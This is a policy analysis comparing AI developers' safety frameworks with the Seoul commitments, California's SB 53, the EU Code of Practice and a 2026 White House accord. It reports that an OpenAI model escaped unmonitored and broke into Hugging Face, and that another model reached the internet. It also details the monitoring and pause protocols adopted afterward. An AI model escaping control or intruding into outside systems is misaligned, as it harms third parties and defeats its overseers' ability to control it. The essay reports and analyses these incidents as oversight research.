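Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February, and later that year it delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, it said the decision was independent of any security incidents. A company can evidently still slow down without a pledge to pause, but Anthropic chose when the delay began and how long it lasted, and nobody outside the company could have required that delay or a longer one.

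OpenAI's practice changed a great deal while its framework stayed the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped in July was not being monitored. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of its most capable models, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they were expected to pause the activity.

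The Tribune reports OpenAI's own evidence that this works better. In a simulation of the July incident, the new system could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models broke into Hugging Face. When another model reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. It has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

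Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was in force both in July, when nobody was watching the model, and in September, when someone responded within 20 minutes. The text was the same in both months, so comparing it would not have revealed this change in monitoring.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI lost some of its capacity to apply the framework in the same month as the Hugging Face incident, without changing the framework's text. Paragraph VI requires "sufficient resources" for this work, and outsiders would need staffing figures to check whether OpenAI still provides them.

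## How the pledge's contents compare with what laws now require

Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Seoul commitments, but since January 2026 California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties from large AI developers that publish an incomplete framework or don't follow their own. The European Union has described what a framework should contain in more detail than California's law or the pledge does.

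California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was signed on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on ten subjects. A company is a large frontier developer if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The biggest American signatories very probably qualify, while a start-up like Magic probably doesn't earn enough.

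The EU's rules are in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act still applies to companies that decline the Code, as Meta did.

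The table compares both texts with the checklist. "More" and "less" mean that a text requires more or less than the pledge does. The EU column uses the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Checklist item | California's SB 53 | EU Code | Compared with the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Thresholds | Approach to defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities | At least one tier per main risk that the model has not reached | California slightly less, EU more |
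| 1b Breach assessable | Approach to assessing thresholds | Tiers must be measurable | California less, EU more |
| 1c Trusted actors' input on thresholds | Nothing | Nothing specific to thresholds | Both less |
| 1d International agreements | Standards, not treaties | Nothing on treaties | Both less |
| 1e Explanation of thresholds | Approach to defining them | Justification of the tiers and their use | California the same, EU more |
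| 1f Examples | Nothing | Risk scenarios, not necessarily in the framework | Both less |
| 2 Mitigations | Approach to mitigations and to securing unreleased weights | Safety and security mitigations for each tier | California the same, EU more |
| 3a Process for a crossed threshold | Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Mitigate, reassess and decide again | California slightly less, EU the same |
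| 3b Residual risk | Nothing | Proceed only if risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | California less, EU more |
| 3c Halt commitment | Nothing | No proceeding while risk is unacceptable | California less, EU about the same |
| 4 Governance | Practices that ensure implementation | Responsibilities and resources at every level | California slightly less, EU more |
| 5 Outside involvement | Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whether and how outsiders influence decisions to proceed | Both narrower |
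| I Risk assessment over time | Includes internal use, with regular summaries to the state | Lighter tests at set points, full assessment before release | Both more |
| V Continued investment | Nothing | Staff, money, information and computing power | California less, EU about the same |
| VII Public transparency | Public framework and a report with each new model | Full documents to the regulator, summaries to the public | California more, EU less |
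| Changes to the framework | Justification within 30 days | Log of how and why the text changed | Both more |

### Thresholds and acceptable risk

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. Read literally, this would let a company explain how it defines thresholds without stating any, which would satisfy item 1e better than item 1a. I doubt many companies would try this, since it is hard to describe the thresholds you use without revealing them. But the wording gives a regulator little basis to object to a vague threshold.

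The Code is firmer, requiring tiers to be measurable and to refer to model capabilities, so "meaningful uplift" alone would probably not qualify. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the Code, shows what a measurable tier could look like. A model reaches the template's cyberattack tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR warns that the mitigations it attaches to the tier may not be sufficient. Still, a company that copied the tier would have a cyber threshold that is easier to assess than those in most frameworks published in 2025.

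A measurable tier doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. It may express its risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". None of the twelve published frameworks states probabilities, but that would therefore not breach the Code either.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 framework set a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A company with a threshold that high must lower it or cover the smaller catastrophes in a second document.

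The two texts also limit how far a company can excuse itself by pointing to competitors. California's law excludes harm from information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A risk is therefore still covered if a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions, so Meta's old "uniquely enable" test would have been a poor fit. The Code makes one exception, exempting a model from the security measures if it is less capable than some freely downloadable model, which seems reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

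### Whether either requires a halt

SB 53 does not require a developer to halt when its mitigations are inadequate. The developer has to describe how it reviews its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it could find them inadequate and deploy anyway if its framework allowed that. If the developer writes a halt rule into its framework, however, ignoring that rule would break the law.

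The Code's wording is close to Seoul's. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must add mitigations and assess the model again, and must withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary. These steps don't include stopping training, so a company might argue that it could continue training while it worked on safeguards. But the "will only proceed" condition explicitly covers development, which counts against that interpretation.

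METR interprets the Code as requiring the framework to include this rule too. The Code calls for a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates risk, which METR takes to cover the decision on whether to proceed. Only half of the twelve frameworks published in 2025 provided for halting both development and deployment, so several companies would have had to add to theirs. As in the pledge, the company judges its own model, but the Code requires it to justify that judgement to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model.

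### Internal use, responsibility and outside testers

The clearest addition in California's SB 53 concerns models that a company uses internally. Developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The Seoul commitments cover development and deployment but don't mention internal use. METR's November 2025 template has a section on internal-use reports that the August version lacked, presumably because METR had added SB 53 to its sources in between.

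The Code's governance provisions cover much of what SaferAI found missing. The Code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk, an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it, and an internal audit function checks the arrangements. A company can comply in other ways, so lacking an audit function wouldn't in itself be a breach. SB 53 requires only "internal governance practices", although it separately makes large developers give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations.

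The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to an established one. Companies can't normally delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. No company had promised anything comparable in its 2025 framework. Neither the Code nor California's law covers everything in paragraph VIII. California's law covers third parties who assess risks and mitigations, but not whether outsiders help to judge the framework or check that the company follows it.

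### Publication and explanations for changes

A framework written for the EU can meet the regulator's requirements without meeting the pledge, because companies give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework but publish only a summarised version, and only "as necessary".

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish the framework itself. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The pledge has a stricter test for withholding information, but SB 53 lets readers see that something has been removed.

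SB 53 and the Code both improve on the pledge's vague clause about changes. Under SB 53, a company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Code requires a log of how and why the framework changed. xAI and Google DeepMind made their unexplained revisions before SB 53 took effect, and Meta made its own afterward. If Meta relies on its new framework under SB 53, it is debatable whether a change log with no reason for dropping the instruction to stop counts as a justification.

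### What a violation costs

Under SB 53, a company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant framework, report a serious incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes materially false statements about its risks or its compliance. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the law's scope, and trivial for the leading developers. Fines for several violations could add up, and a court finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. But fines alone are unlikely to stop a company from releasing an important model.

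Penalizing companies for not following their own frameworks may also encourage them to write weaker ones. A company that writes "we will halt development" can be penalized if it doesn't, but "we may consider halting development" is almost impossible to violate, so lawyers now have a reason to prefer vague wording. The law does little to counter this, because it requires companies to cover ten subjects but doesn't say how firmly they must commit themselves on any of them. Companies could therefore follow their frameworks more closely while promising less, and a study that scored only the texts would show the weaker promises but not the better adherence.

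### Anthropic's two frameworks

A company can avoid this problem by keeping its legal document separate from its more ambitious one. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic describes it as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and reflects what it considers best practice. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents.

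The result of checking Anthropic against the Seoul commitments now depends on which document you check. The table uses Anthropic's own summaries from July 2026.

| Risk | Responsible Scaling Policy thresholds | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Yes |
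| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Not listed |

Neither Anthropic's voluntary policy nor its compliance framework covers all the risks the company addresses. The compliance framework has a threshold for cyberattacks, which the voluntary policy still lacks, but it omits automated research. Anthropic also moved its coverage of nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework, so comparing only the 2025 and 2026 versions of the policy would wrongly suggest that the company had dropped the subject.

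Anthropic lists two frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and the strict reading of the pledge doesn't help in that case. Both are public statements of standing policy, so I think a fair check should count both. It should also record which document supplies each element, because the consequences differ. Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary policy without giving California a justification, and SB 53 did not require the company to keep its former pause pledge in either document.

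The law may not fully separate a company's voluntary policy from the framework SB 53 requires. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which also describes the voluntary policy quite well. Its ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages such risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could still violate that ban by publicly promising a safeguard in its voluntary policy that it knew it didn't have.

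### Whether the law has filled any gaps

There is no sign that either set of rules has led any of the six signatories without a public framework to publish one. This is weak evidence about the rules' influence, because most of the six probably fall below California's revenue threshold, and Mistral can deal with the AI Office privately.

There is better evidence that regulation led companies with existing frameworks to add to them. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which its voluntary thresholds don't. It groups its risks almost exactly as the Code does, under cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This similarity and the publication date make regulation the likely cause. Google DeepMind also added a manipulation threshold in 2025, and its revised text replaces a more informative list of sources with "post-market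 monitoring", the Code's term. If the Code influenced that revision, it added a risk but also made some of the wording vaguer. These additions widen the range of risks that companies cover but do little to supply the elements that were missing, such as outside input on thresholds.

No regulator is publicly known to have found a signatory's framework incomplete. In California such a finding would probably come through a lawsuit by the attorney general, which would be hard to miss, but the AI Office could ask a company to fix its framework without disclosing the request. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a private class action over the Hugging Face break-in cites SB 53. The plaintiffs use it to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously. The lawsuit doesn't show whether OpenAI's framework has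 the required contents, and private plaintiffs can't collect SB 53's penalties.

### The White House Joint Commitment

The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* shows that this is the same document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

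Each company promises four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. The company will monitor its models internally during training and deployment, and a team will check whether the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

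The last two layers go beyond paragraphs VI and VIII of the Seoul commitments because they require a board committee and an outside evaluator. Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had made substantial promises of outside checks in their 2025 frameworks, so the other four have taken on a new commitment. The auditor's task is also broader than the procedural review in Anthropic's policy, because the auditor must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".

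The document contains no thresholds, no promise to halt, and no request that companies put any of this in a published framework. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. For now, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the text doesn't require anyone to publish their findings.
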